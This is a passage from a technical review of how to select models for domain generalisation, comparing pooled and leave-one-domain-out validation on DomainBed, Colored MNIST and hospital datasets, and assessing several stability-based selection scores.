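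Satellite images from later years and photographs from new cameras are realistic targets. The line is useful information for someone who faces one of these shifts, whether or not the dataset is a good test of invariance methods. The objection therefore goes too far if it treats every line as a sign of a flawed benchmark.

A positive line also doesn't prove that the models don't use spurious features. The first three classifiers in the table of weights above all use one and would do better without it. In the satellite experiment with correct labels, the relation stayed positive even though the training data linked region to label. The line shows that, within a given pool, models with higher source accuracy also tend to have higher accuracy on a given target. A better model may still exist outside the pool or off the line.

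A model with higher average accuracy can also do much worse on some of the images. In a Colored MNIST target where colour disagrees with the label 20% of the time, the colour classifier has 80% accuracy and the shape classifier 75%. The colour classifier also has higher source accuracy, so selecting on source accuracy gives the model with the higher target accuracy. But the colour classifier is wrong on every image whose colour disagrees with the label, while the shape classifier is right on 75% of them. In a medical dataset, if such images came mostly from one group of patients, selecting on average accuracy would favour a model whose errors fall mostly on that group.

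Miller and colleagues partly address this for satellite images, where they measured target accuracy in the worst region and still found an $R^2$ of 0.984. That result covers groups defined by region, but not by other features.

The evidence therefore supports using pooled validation by default to choose among ordinary ERM models when the target resembles a new sample collected by a similar procedure, but not to set an invariance penalty when the user expects the relation between a feature and the label to change.

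### Finding out which case applies

Labels from an earlier target are the best evidence of whether source accuracy is a good guide. For example, a company that has deployed models at several hospitals may receive labels from some of them months later. It can then plot each candidate's source accuracy against its accuracy at those hospitals. Miller and colleagues found that a trend often holds across a range of related shifts, so a clear line for past hospitals is a reason to expect one for the next. The plot should include candidates with strong penalties, because a pool of similar ERM models could not reveal a conflict between source and target accuracy.

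Without such labels, the user can hold out one source domain at a time and make the same plot. A negative relation or a wide scatter is a clear warning against relying on source accuracy. A positive line is weaker evidence in favour of relying on it, because the source domains may all share the same spurious relation. In Colored MNIST, the colour classifier is more accurate than the shape classifier in both source domains, so the plots would favour colour and would not show the reversal in the target.

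It also helps to train the same configuration several times with different random seeds. If the runs have nearly equal source accuracy but very different accuracy on a held-out domain, as the Camelyon17 models did on the new hospital, a user cannot choose between them by source accuracy. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) instead measures how often models agree with each other, which is also possible on unlabelled target data.

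If the user can name a suspicious feature, they can usually find source examples where it points to the wrong label and compare the candidates on them. In Colored MNIST, colour disagrees with the label in 15% of the source images. The colour classifier gets none of these right and the shape classifier gets 75% right, although the colour classifier is more accurate overall. Such a reversal means the candidates differ in how much they rely on the feature. For the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues, a similar check is to measure performance within each hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help. Performance was much lower within hospitals than on the pooled films.

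The user should also have an expert recheck a random sample of the training labels. If 10% are wrong and a network still reproduces every training label, it has memorised the errors. This makes source accuracy less trustworthy, and the user should add candidate models that stopped training earlier.

None of these checks can rule out a reversal that has never occurred in the available data, so the user still has to judge how likely one is. Suppose the target either resembles the average of the Colored MNIST source domains or reverses colour as in world A. Choosing shape lowers accuracy by 10 points in the first case and raises it by 65 in the second. Shape therefore has the higher expected accuracy if the probability of a reversal is above 10/75, or about 13%. A user who also wants to limit the worst outcome should choose shape at an even lower probability.

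## Selecting with labelled source domains only

A user with no target data has to score every candidate model on the source domains. The two usual methods are pooled source validation and leave-one-domain-out validation. In a comparison across seven image datasets, selecting models by leave-one-domain-out validation gave worse results on average than pooled validation for every training method, even though it looks closer to real use.

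### The two rules step by step

Pooled source validation works as follows:

1. Split every source domain at random into a large part for training and a small part for validation, for example 80% and 20%.
2. For each setting, train one model on the large parts of all the source domains.
3. Combine the small parts and keep the model with the highest accuracy on them.

Leave-one-domain-out validation has a different inner loop:

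1. For one setting, train a model on all source domains except one, and measure its accuracy on the domain left out.
2. Repeat this for every source domain and average the accuracies.
3. Do the same for every other setting, then take the setting with the highest average and train a final model with it on all the source domains.

With $n$ settings and $m$ source domains, the first rule needs $n$ fits and the second needs $nm + 1$. For the 45 candidates in the earlier example, the first rule needs 45 fits, while the second needs 136 with three source domains or 406 with nine.

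Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz state the assumption behind each rule. Pooled validation assumes that source and target examples have similar distributions. Leave-one-domain-out validation assumes that the source and target domains all come from one distribution over domains, and that the user wants the highest expected accuracy under it.

Even if the second assumption holds, the sample is tiny, because each source domain counts as one observation. Suppose candidate A beats candidate B by 4 points on the first left-out domain, loses by 2 on the second and wins by 1 on the third. A leads by 1 point on average, but the standard error of that lead is 1.7 points. More images from the same three domains would barely reduce the standard error.

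The rule also scores models that the user will never deploy. With three source domains, each scored model trains on two, while the final model trains on all three. The setting that works best with less data and less variety may not work best for the final model.

If a setting produced the same classifier whichever domain was left out of training, its leave-one-domain-out score would be its average accuracy over the source domains. Pooled validation measures the same average when the domains are equally large. So apart from domain size and sampling noise, the two rules disagree only about settings whose models change when a domain is left out. The disagreement is useful if those changes resemble what will happen in the target domain.

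Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz mention two other proposals that need no target data. One is to choose the settings that work best across all the domains of a different dataset, which helps only if the two datasets are closely related. The other is to choose the model with the lowest training objective, $R + \lambda P$, on validation data. This can compare learning rates at a fixed penalty weight $\lambda$, but it can't choose $\lambda$ itself. The penalty $P$ is never negative, so the lowest achievable value of the objective cannot fall as $\lambda$ grows, and choosing by this score would favour $\lambda = 0$.

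### DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built a software testbed called DomainBed to compare training methods under the same conditions. Four of its seven datasets, Colored MNIST, PACS, VLCS and Office-Home, appeared above. The other three are Rotated MNIST, where the domains are six rotation angles; TerraIncognita, with photographs of wild animals taken by automatic cameras at four locations; and DomainNet, with about 587,000 images of 345 kinds of object in six styles.

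Each domain served in turn as the target, with the others as sources. For every method and target, the researchers drew 20 random settings and applied three selection rules to the resulting models: pooled validation, leave-one-domain-out validation and oracle selection. They repeated the study three times with new settings, data splits and starting weights, so that their error bars would include variation from the random search. In total, they trained 45,900 networks.

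The chance that at least one of twenty settings falls in the best tenth of the search range is $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or 88%. The researchers later tried larger searches and found no significant improvement.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's paper has two versions with somewhat different numbers. The first, from July 2020, compares nine methods. The second, published at the ICLR conference in 2021, compares fourteen and draws on 58,000 models. The table gives numbers from both versions, and the figures after it come from the July 2020 version unless otherwise noted.

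| Version and data | Method | Pooled | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020, all seven datasets | ERM | 67.0% | 63.8% | 68.9% |
| July 2020, all seven datasets | IRM | 66.0% | 62.9% | 69.2% |
| July 2020, Colored MNIST | ERM | 52.0% | 34.2% | 58.5% |
| July 2020, Colored MNIST | IRM | 51.8% | 36.3% | 70.2% |
| ICLR 2021, all seven datasets | ERM | 66.6% | 63.2% | 68.7% |
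| ICLR 2021, all seven datasets | IRM | 65.4% | 62.0% | 66.9% |
| ICLR 2021, Colored MNIST | ERM | 51.5% | 36.7% | 57.8% |
| ICLR 2021, Colored MNIST | IRM | 52.0% | 40.3% | 67.7% |

Pooled validation gave a higher average than leave-one-domain-out validation, the other source-only rule, for every method in both versions (nine in 2020 and fourteen in 2021). Its lead in the 2021 version ranged from 2.1 to 5.0 points.

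Most of ERM's gap between the two rules comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, ERM averages 69.5% with pooled validation and 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out validation, so the gap shrinks from 3.2 points to 0.8. Pooled validation still leads for all nine methods on the other six datasets, by 0.2 to 2.5 points. It is the better default on this evidence, but the choice of rule often matters little on natural images.

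Comparing pooled validation with oracle selection shows how much a better rule could gain. For ERM, the gain averages about two points across the seven datasets, but most of it comes from Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and TerraIncognita (5.5 points). The average gain on the other five is only 0.4 points, so on most of these datasets even a perfect selection rule would hardly improve on pooled validation, at least with these candidates.

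Oracle selection isn't a strict upper limit, though. It could use only the last checkpoint of each run, which ruled out early stopping. In the 2021 version, IRM scored 28.0% on DomainNet with oracle selection and 33.9% with pooled validation, although both figures have standard errors of several points.

IRM's small lead over ERM under oracle selection in 2020 came entirely from Colored MNIST, and in the 2021 version ERM was ahead. With pooled or oracle selection, no method in either version beat ERM by more than one point on average. With leave-one-domain-out validation, CORAL led ERM by 1.8 points in the 2021 version. The researchers report that none of the improvements in 2021 was statistically significant. The differences are small partly because many methods become nearly identical to ERM when their penalty weight is near zero, so a search that includes such weights will rarely end up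 far below ERM.

The 2021 version recommends either ERM or CORAL, which had the highest average accuracy under pooled validation, at 67.5%. It also shows that the choice of network can matter more than the choice of method. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 raised ERM's accuracy by about 5 points on average across the five datasets that do not use MNIST digits.

### Why leaving a domain out fails on Colored MNIST

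Colored MNIST has three domains, where colour disagrees with the label in 10%, 20% and 90% of images. If one is the target, two source domains remain, so leaving one out for validation means training on a single domain.

Suppose the target is the 10% domain. Pooled validation trains on the 20% and 90% domains together, where colour disagrees with the label about 55% of the time. Colour is then nearly useless, so even ERM learns shape and does well on the target. Leave-one-domain-out validation never gives the network this mixture:

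- Trained on the 20% domain alone, the network learns that red means 1. In the 90% domain, this rule is right 10% of the time.
- Trained on the 90% domain alone, the network learns that red means 0. In the 20% domain, this rule is right 20% of the time.

A setting that makes the network learn its training domain well therefore gets an average score of 15%. A setting under which the network learns almost nothing, and so guesses, gets 50% and is selected instead. A network that learned shape would score 75%, but training on a single domain does not favour this, because colour predicts the label better than shape in each domain.

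The table repeats this calculation for every target and adds ERM's actual results.

| Target | Source domains | Score for learning colour | Score for guessing | ERM with pooled validation | ERM with leave-one-domain-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% and 90% | 15% | 50% | 72.7% | 46.0% |
| 20% | 10% and 90% | 10% | 50% | 73.2% | 46.6% |
| 90% | 10% and 20% | 85% | 50% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

The actual results fit this explanation, which is an inference from the numbers rather than something the researchers tested. In the first two rows, the models chosen by leaving a domain out are close to guessing. IRM's results are even closer, at 49.3% and 49.5%. (One passage in the paper gives the middle disagreement rate as 30%, but the result tables use 20%.)

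An invariance penalty can't help when there is only one training domain, because there is no other domain to compare it with. The variance in risk across domains that REx penalises is zero, CORAL has no second covariance matrix to match, and IRMv1 only requires that rescaling the outputs would not improve the fit in that one domain. The rule therefore tests every penalty weight under conditions where none can work.

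In the last row, both rules fail because colour predicts the label well in both source domains. Both therefore favour models that use colour, and accuracy on the target is 10%. IRM's target accuracy is 10.1% with pooled validation, 10.0% with leave-one-domain-out validation and 65.2% with oracle selection. The breakdown by target in *Fishr* (2021), which matches the averages of the 2021 version, gives IRM 10.2% with pooled validation and 58.5% with oracle selection. In both sets of results, the search had produced a model that used shape, but pooled validation did not select it.

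The average for Colored MNIST hides this. It is near chance, at 52%, because it combines accuracies of about 73% on two targets with 10% on the other.

These networks also trained on much smaller batches than the original ones, which makes the penalty a noisier measure of invariance. *How Does Distribution Matching Help Domain Generalization* (2024) points out that the original IRM experiment used batches of 25,000 images, whereas DomainBed's batches have at most about 500.

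Leave-one-domain-out validation could work better with one more source domain. Suppose all three domains are sources and the user needs a model for a fourth. When the reversed (90%) domain is left out, ERM learns colour from the other two and scores 10%. When either of the others is left out, the training data include the reversed domain, so ERM learns shape and scores 75%. Its average is 53%. A model with a penalty strong enough to make it use shape each time would score 75% in every domain, so the rule would choose the strong penalty. Pooled validation would not distinguish the two models, because ERM also learns shape when trained on all three domains together.

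This requires at least two domains in every inner fit, and a source domain that already shows the kind of change the user is worried about. With only the 10% and 20% domains, no split would reveal that the correlation between colour and label can reverse.

### A new rule tested on new datasets

DomainBed leaves open whether a selection rule that makes better use of left-out domains could beat pooled validation. Anyone who designs such a rule by looking at benchmark results has used target labels indirectly, even if the rule uses only source data. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2024) warns that information about the test domain can leak even under DomainBed's standard protocol. A fair test of a new rule needs datasets that were not used to design it.

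Zaveri ran such a test after a first attempt had failed. In the first attempt, each setting's score was the average of the mean and the lowest accuracy across the left-out source domains. The data were PACS and 8,000 product reviews from four categories, and each search tried 100 settings. With an adaptive search, selecting by this score gave target accuracy 0.12 points lower than pooled validation on PACS (95% interval for the difference −1.03 to +0.83) and 0.34 points lower on the reviews (−0.65 to −0.05), where it did worse in nine of ten repetitions. It also needed three fits per setting instead of one.

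A weak search doesn't seem to explain this. The adaptive search found settings with higher source scores than random search did, but the new rule still did no better than pooled validation on the targets.

For the second study, Zaveri gave every selection rule the same 64 candidates. They differed in two learning-rate settings, weight decay, dropout, label smoothing and one setting of the optimiser. Zaveri first measured the target accuracy of all 64 on each of the eight targets in VLCS and Office-Home, and used the results to design a rule:

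1. Keep the 16 candidates with the highest pooled validation accuracy.
2. For each of them, measure the accuracy on every left-out source domain, and subtract the standard deviation of these accuracies from their mean.
3. Choose the candidate with the highest result, averaged over several training runs.

A candidate with accuracies of 70%, 80% and 90% has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 8.2, so it scores 71.8. One with 76%, 78% and 80% has a lower mean but scores 76.4, so the rule chooses it.

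Zaveri then applied the rule, without further changes, to 14 new targets: the four camera locations of TerraIncognita and the ten car models of SVIRO, a collection of computer-generated images of rear seats. Zaveri measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

| Dataset | Targets | Change from pooled validation | Wins | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraIncognita | 4 | +0.444 points | 2 | 2 |
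| SVIRO | 10 | −0.251 points | 3 | 7 |
| Both, weighted equally | 14 | +0.097 points | 5 | 9 |

The 95% interval for the combined change runs from −0.685 to +0.960 points, so the change could be a modest improvement or a modest loss.

The positive sign of the average means little, because it depends on giving the two datasets equal weight, as Zaveri had planned. If each of the 14 targets counted equally, the average would be −0.05 points. The sign also depends on a single camera location, where the new rule gained 2.7 points. Without that location, the equally weighted average would be about −0.28. The largest loss was 4.3 points, on one of the car models.

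On all 14 targets, the new rule chose a setting with a better leave-one-domain-out score than the one chosen by pooled validation. Only five of these settings had higher accuracy on the target, so the leave-one-domain-out score was a poor guide to target accuracy.

### How good the pooled choice was

Across the eight development targets, the average regret relative to the best of the 64 candidates was 0.94 points for pooled validation and 2.06 points for the leave-one-domain-out mean. Subtracting the standard deviation from that mean, without first making a shortlist, reduced the regret to 1.16 points.

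These figures are meaningful because the 64 candidates differed in quality. The best candidate beat the median one by between 2.8 and 9.5 points, depending on the target, so pooled validation captured most of the available gain. Some of the remaining 0.94 points is probably luck, because the highest of 64 noisy scores usually overestimates that candidate's true performance.

The rank correlations are more mixed. The leave-one-domain-out mean had a slightly higher average rank correlation with target accuracy than pooled validation on Office-Home (0.98 against 0.94), but a lower one on VLCS (0.67 against 0.81). A high correlation over the whole pool can come from ranking the bad candidates correctly, which doesn't help a user who has to choose among the good ones.

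The results also show how easily a researcher could be misled when improving a rule. On the 14 new targets, the frozen rule won five times and lost three when its choice was among the top eight by pooled validation, and lost all six times when its choice ranked between ninth and sixteenth. That suggests a shortlist of eight, but when Zaveri later tested this version over all four datasets, it was 0.37 points worse than pooled validation, while the original shortlist of 16 was 0.09 points better. None of the nine alternatives in this later comparison had more wins than losses.

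Zaveri also picked whichever of the ten rules, including pooled validation, did best on three of the datasets and applied it to the fourth. On average, this scored 0.43 points lower than always using pooled validation. All four datasets had already informed the work, so these later results are only exploratory.

### Variation between training runs

Selection is difficult partly because the same setting gives different results with different random seeds. When Zaveri trained one setting repeatedly, changing only the seed, target accuracy typically had a standard deviation of 2.3 points on TerraIncognita and 1.2 points on SVIRO. On 11 of the 14 targets, whether the frozen rule's choice or the pooled choice was more accurate depended on the seed.

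Measuring small differences between settings therefore takes many runs. If the runs are independent and each has a standard deviation of 2.25 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 3.2 points. Reducing the standard error of the average difference to a quarter of a point would take about 160 runs of each setting. Using the same seeds for both settings can reduce this number, but the sign changes suggest that it does not remove the problem.

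A user who compares single runs will often pick the luckier run instead of the better setting. Running the top few candidates two or three times is probably a better use of computing time than a more elaborate score. In Zaveri's test, the extra leave-one-domain-out fits nearly tripled the work, from 2,688 fits to 7,584, even though only 16 of the 64 candidates per target needed them. Scoring all 64 this way would have taken another 14,688 fits.

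These results are limited because Zaveri trained only the last block and classifier of a small network, ResNet-18, for just 200 steps. On TerraIncognita, both rules chose models with a balanced accuracy of only 20% to 31%, so that part of the test compared weak models. Two datasets are also too few to say how the rule would do on others. In datasets with four domains, leaving out a source domain for testing meant each model trained on two domains instead of three, so the study can't separate the benefit of testing on a new domain from the harm of training on fewer.

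The study's most important limit for invariance training is that all 64 candidates used ordinary ERM. They differed in settings for which source accuracy is usually a good guide, as in the results of Miller and colleagues. The study supports using pooled validation to choose a learning rate or the amount of dropout, but it provides no evidence about choosing a penalty weight, where pooled validation inherently favours weak penalties.

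### Evidence from hospitals

Hospital data provide a more realistic test than cartoons and sketches. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues, 2021) compared eight domain generalisation methods on medical images and on time series from patient records at several sites. On the images, the methods did not consistently improve on ERM, much as in DomainBed. On the time series, some methods made limited gains under certain shifts that the researchers had created.

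That study is mainly about training methods, so it supports ERM as a starting point in medicine more than it supports a particular selection rule. Pooled validation would go wrong in a newer experiment on pathology slides by Carretero and colleagues. A validation set taken from the training hospitals would contain the same link between diagnosis and hospital as the training slides, so a model would score higher by using that link.

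Hospitals are also rarely the same size. If one hospital supplies 90% of the validation films, pooled accuracy is mostly the accuracy at that hospital. The user can instead measure performance at each hospital and average the results. For a measure like AUC, this also prevents a model from scoring higher by recognising which hospital a film came from, as it could with the chest X-rays of Zech and colleagues.

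### A default procedure

For a user who expects the target to resemble a new sample collected in a similar way, the evidence supports a simple procedure:

1. Start from a strong pretrained network and train it with ERM, using about 20 random settings.
2. Split each source domain into training and validation parts, and keep images of the same patient or object on the same side of the split.
3. Score each setting on the validation parts, giving every domain equal weight.
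4. Train the best three or four settings again with new seeds, and choose the one with the highest average score.
5. Run leave-one-domain-out validation on the chosen setting only, as a check. With three source domains, this costs three more fits.

A user who expects a relation between a feature and the label to change should not choose the penalty weight this way. If there are at least three source domains and they already show the kind of change the user expects, leave-one-domain-out validation is a reasonable way to compare a few weights. Otherwise the source data can't determine the weight, and the user has to choose it based on an assumption about the target.

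The pooled score also predicts target accuracy poorly, even when selecting by it yields a good model. In Zaveri's first study, the selected settings had an average validation score of 94.4% on PACS, but the final models scored 73.5% on the targets. Such a large drop is normal and does not show that another candidate would have done better.

Other signs are more serious:

- **Accuracy below guessing on a left-out domain.** If a model gets 10% on a balanced problem with two classes, it has learned a relation that is reversed in that domain. This could happen again in the target.
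- **A winner that has learned almost nothing.** When leave-one-domain-out validation chooses a model close to guessing, as it did on Colored MNIST, the inner fits have failed and their ranking is useless.
- **A penalty weight at the bottom of its range.** Pooled validation has then probably returned to ERM, and the user should not describe the result as a test of the invariance method.
- **A winner that changes with the seed or with the removal of one source domain.** If the competing candidates also have similar scores on the left-out domains, the choice between them matters little. If those scores differ by many points, the source data do not support a choice.

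None of these signs would appear if the 10% and 20% domains of Colored MNIST were the only sources and the correlation between colour and label were reversed in the target.

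## Adding stability to the score, or averaging models instead of choosing

In Colored MNIST, colour's relation to the label differs between the source domains, while shape's stays the same, and pooled accuracy doesn't capture this difference. Several selection rules are meant to use such information by scoring a model's stability as well as its accuracy. An alternative is to average the candidate models, so that the result depends less on choosing the right one.

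Zaveri's rule also combined accuracy with stability, but it gave no clear gain on datasets that were not used to design it. For the other proposals too, a gain is more convincing on datasets that were not used to design the rule.

### Validation accuracy minus variation

Ye and colleagues turn their theory into a selection score:

$$\text{score}(f) = \text{Acc}(f) - r_0\,\mathcal{V}(f)$$

Here $\text{Acc}$ is the pooled validation accuracy, $\mathcal{V}$ is the model's estimated variation across the source domains, and $r_0$ sets how much accuracy is needed to offset a unit of variation. The features are the 2,048 outputs of the last layer before the classifier. The method estimates each feature's distribution in every class and domain with kernel density estimation, which places a small bump at every observed value and adds up the bumps. It computes each feature's variation from these estimates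 and averages over all the features.

The theory's bounds use the largest variation of any weighted sum of features, so they do not support averaging the variation of individual features instead. The average can miss variation that appears only in combinations of features. It also dilutes a problem confined to a few features. If colour affected only one feature out of 2,048, a variation of 0.1 in that feature would add only about 0.00005 to the average.

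The right value of $r_0$ depends on the expansion function, which is unknown. Ye and colleagues therefore estimate $r_0$ from the candidate models, as the standard deviation of validation accuracy divided by the standard deviation of variation. They leave out models more than ten points below the best validation accuracy, because a very strong penalty can ruin a model and distort the ratio.

They tested the score on 200 ResNet-50 models per target, which came from 40 settings of five training methods with five runs each.

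| Dataset | Target accuracy, pooled validation | Target accuracy, Ye and colleagues' score | Average gain | Largest gain on one target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 84.9% | 86.6% | 1.7 points | 3.5 points |
| Office-Home | 67.1% | 68.1% | 1.0 point | 3.9 points |
| VLCS | 75.7% | 76.3% | 0.6 points | 2.2 points |

Selecting by the score gave a better model on nine of the twelve targets, the same model on two, and a worse model on one. More than half of the total gain comes from two targets, the artistic pictures in PACS and Office-Home. Without them, the average gain falls from 1.1 points to 0.6. The paper gives no error bars.

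The rule was not developed independently of these datasets. Ye and colleagues write that they found the average variation enough in practice to improve selection, which suggests that results influenced the form of the score. They had also used labels from all four Office-Home domains to study the expansion function. The test also provides little evidence about strong invariance penalties, because it used IRM penalty weights of only 1 and 10, compared with 100 or more in the original Colored MNIST experiment.

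### How the weight decides the winner

Suppose the pool contains only the colour and shape classifiers from Colored MNIST. The colour classifier has a validation accuracy of 0.85 and a variation of 0.1, while the shape classifier has an accuracy of 0.75 and a variation of 0. Their scores are $0.85 - 0.1r_0$ and 0.75, so the shape classifier scores higher only if $r_0$ is above 1.

The estimate of $r_0$ cannot settle this. With two candidates, the ratio of standard deviations is the difference in accuracy divided by the difference in variation, here 0.1/0.1 = 1. The scores are then equal, as they would be for any two candidates where the more accurate one also varies more. The winner therefore depends on the other models in the pool:

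| Third candidate | Estimated $r_0$ | Colour's score | Shape's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| Accuracy 0.76, variation 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.755 | 0.750 |
| Accuracy 0.76, variation 0.05 | 1.10 | 0.740 | 0.750 |

The third candidate is never selected, but its variation determines which of the other two is. A user could change which model is selected by adding a few mediocre models to the search.

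A weight chosen by hand amounts to a guess about the target. With the same source data, the $r_0$ that makes the score equal the colour classifier's target accuracy is 7.5 if colour disagrees with the label 90% of the time in the target, 1.5 if it disagrees 30% of the time, and 0 if it disagrees 15% of the time.

### Source risk plus a distance between domains

Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, propose choosing the model with the smallest value of

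$$(1 - \alpha) \times \text{source risk} + \alpha \times \text{distance between domains}$$

on the validation data. The risk is cross-entropy. The distance is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar examples are within and between domains, and is zero when the features have the same distribution. The researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.2. For each setting, they also consider only checkpoints whose validation loss lies between the 5th and 50th percentiles.

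They argue that lowering the maximum allowed source risk can never reduce the smallest achievable distance between source and target. This is true, because a stricter limit leaves fewer representations to choose from. They conclude that a trade-off is unavoidable, but their proof also allows the distance to stay the same. If Colored MNIST had no label noise, for example, shape would predict the label with zero error and have the same relation to it in every domain, so there would be no trade-off.

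They compared the rule with pooled validation for twelve training methods, not including ERM. For Colored MNIST, they used only the target where colour is reversed. The averages below are over the twelve methods.

| Dataset | Methods with higher accuracy | Average, pooled validation | Average, Lyu and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 7 of 12 | 84.4% | 84.0% |
| VLCS | 8 of 12 | 78.0% | 78.5% |
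| Colored MNIST | 9 of 12 | 10.2% | 11.4% |

On PACS, the rule helped most methods but lowered the average, because three methods lost between 2.6 and 4.4 points. On Colored MNIST, the best result was 15.6%, far below the 50% from guessing. This result is expected from a distance that ignores labels, because colour satisfies feature matching when the labels are balanced.

Lyu and colleagues report that their results were stable for $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.3, but the choice between two models can still change within that range. For example, if one model has a risk of 0.50 and a distance of 0.30, and another has a risk of 0.60 and a distance of 0.05, the first scores better at $\alpha = 0.2$ and the second at $\alpha = 0.3$. They acknowledge that they have no automatic way to set $\alpha$ and that the best value may differ between datasets. They did not fix the rule on some datasets and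 test it on others.

### Simpler models for new domains

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, argue that what matters most is a model's complexity. Like Dwork and colleagues, they assume randomly drawn domains. With $n$ source domains and $m$ examples from each, the average risk over new domains is, with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, no more than

$$\text{source risk} + 2\mathcal{R}_{mn} + 2\mathcal{R}_{n} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2mn}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

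$\mathcal{R}$ is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the available models can fit random labels. The terms with $n$ alone do not shrink when the user collects more examples from the same domains. A model meant for new domains should therefore be simpler than one meant for new examples from the source domains. The bound is too loose to predict an error rate, because with three source domains and $\delta = 0.05$ the last term is about 2.4, while the loss never exceeds 1.

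They tested the prediction with linear classifiers on fixed features, mostly from networks pretrained without labels. The setting $C$ controls how complex the classifier may be. On all six datasets, the best $C$ was lower for a new domain than for the source domains.

Leave-one-domain-out validation also chose a lower $C$ than pooled validation. It gave higher target accuracy in eight of eleven comparisons and was never more than 0.2 points worse. The average gain was 1.9 points. The largest gain was on TerraIncognita, from 38.8% to 45.4%, where pooled validation had chosen a $C$ about 250 times as large.

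This contradicts the DomainBed results, where pooled validation did better. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to noise from tuning neural networks with only 20 random hyperparameter combinations. Their own result is not decisive, although they consider it so, because they tuned one hyperparameter of a linear classifier, which they could search thoroughly. Zaveri varied six hyperparameters of a neural network and found lower regret with pooled validation on VLCS and Office-Home. It therefore seems reasonable to use leave-one-domain-out validation to set the regularisation of a simple classifier on frozen features, but not to assume that it works better for whole networks.

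This evidence meets the standard better than the evidence for the two scores above, since the theory predicted the direction of the effect and leave-one-domain-out validation has no weight to fit. But none of the six datasets reverses a spurious relation. Complexity would be a poor guide if one did, because recognising a colour is simpler than recognising a digit.

### Calibration among the most accurate checkpoints

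A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the images to which it gives a 70% probability of label 1 have that label. If this holds in every source domain, the average label given the model's output is the same in all of them, which is mean invariance. In Colored MNIST, a colour model fitted to the pooled data gives red images a probability of 85%, but the true figures are 80% in one source domain and 90% in the other. A shape model can be calibrated in both domains.

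*Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses calibration to choose among checkpoints from a single training run. It keeps the checkpoints whose source accuracy is within 0.5 points of the best, then ranks them by a combination of cross-entropy and calibration error on the source validation data.

The shortlist is essential. Without it, choosing by calibration error on Office-Home picked the untrained network in about 95% of runs, with a target accuracy of around 2%. But the shortlist also limits which models can be chosen. On the source domains of Colored MNIST, predicting from shape is ten points less accurate than predicting from colour, so a tolerance of 0.5 points would exclude a shape-based model before calibration errors were compared.

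Liu and colleagues developed the rule on PACS source data, without looking at target results, and then applied it to 360 runs on Office-Home and TerraIncognita. Average target accuracy rose by 0.21 points, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to +0.50. The predicted probabilities also improved slightly, with clearer evidence than for accuracy, as calibration error and cross-entropy both fell. The test was nearly independent, but the researchers had not fixed beforehand how to combine the two measures. The results support using the rule to get better probabilities, but don't show a reliable gain in accuracy. Over all 540 runs, including those on PACS, 14% lost at least one point of target accuracy.

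### Stability across paired images

Mahbub and Biswas (2026), in *STAMP*, measure stability with pairs of source images that should receive similar predictions. Let $SV$ be the average squared distance between a model's outputs for such pairs, and $AV$ the same average for random pairs. The score is

$$\text{STAMP} = 1 - \frac{SV}{AV}$$

If the pairs are independent draws from the same group, the score estimates the share of the output's variance that lies between groups. Higher scores are better. For one chest X-ray model, $SV$ was 0.0050 and $AV$ was 0.0224, which gives a score of 0.78.

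The researchers scored 44 models with 2,000 pairs of consecutive films of the same patient from the NIH collection. They compared the resulting ranking with the models' ranking by AUC on four other datasets. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

| Target | STAMP | Source AUC |
|---|---|---|
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 0.855 | 0.861 |
| CheXpert (United States) | 0.851 | 0.869 |
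| MIMIC-CXR (United States) | 0.844 | 0.887 |
| RSNA (pneumonia only) | 0.311 | 0.291 |
| Average | 0.715 | 0.727 |

Mahbub and Biswas call STAMP the best source-only score, but they treat source AUC as a labelled reference and leave it out of that comparison. Anyone who trained the models has source labels and can use source AUC, which ranked the models slightly better than STAMP on average. RSNA also consists of NIH films with new annotations, so it doesn't count as a new hospital.

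STAMP contains information that source AUC lacks. After controlling for source AUC, its rank correlation with performance on VinDr-CXR is 0.545, and also controlling for model size barely changes this. A user might therefore gain from combining the two, but would have to choose a weight, as with the score of Ye and colleagues. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how well STAMP predicts which models do better than their source AUC suggests, with correlations of 0.41 to 0.51 in the main text and 0.66 to 0.75 in the appendix.

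The results were stronger for 27 models trained on ImageNet, where each pair was two photographs of the same class. The rank correlations with accuracy on five shifted datasets ranged from 0.905 to 0.984. Controlling for ImageNet accuracy lowered the range to 0.66 to 0.95.

Nine targets is a broad test, but the rule was not the same for all of them. The ImageNet version rescales the outputs and excludes some models, and a pneumonia-only version raised the RSNA correlation to 0.663. Both sets of candidates also consist mostly of different architectures, so the results provide little evidence about choosing a penalty weight for a single architecture.

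The theory adds little support, because the main term in the paper's approximate bound on target error is $4(1 - \text{STAMP})/\text{STAMP}$, which is about 0.97 even for the highest-scoring chest model.

### What the pairs assume

The user's choice of pairs determines which changes a model is expected to ignore. Two X-rays of the same patient may differ in posture, breathing or scanner settings, which should not affect the output. But the patient may also have developed pneumonia between visits, and a model that correctly detects this gets a lower score. Mahbub and Biswas checked whether outputs differed more when a patient's recorded diagnosis had changed. For many models, the outputs differed less, so the pairs do not cleanly separate irrelevant changes from relevant ones.

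Comparing pairs also cannot detect a shortcut that both images share. A network that outputs only each hospital's pneumonia rate would get a perfect score of 1, because both films of a patient come from the same hospital, so $SV$ is 0.

The choice of pairs can reverse the result on Colored MNIST. Suppose the colour and shape classifiers output only 0 or 1, and the user pools the two source domains.

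| Pairs | Colour's score | Shape's score |
|---|---|---|
| Two images with the same label | 0.49 | 0.25 |
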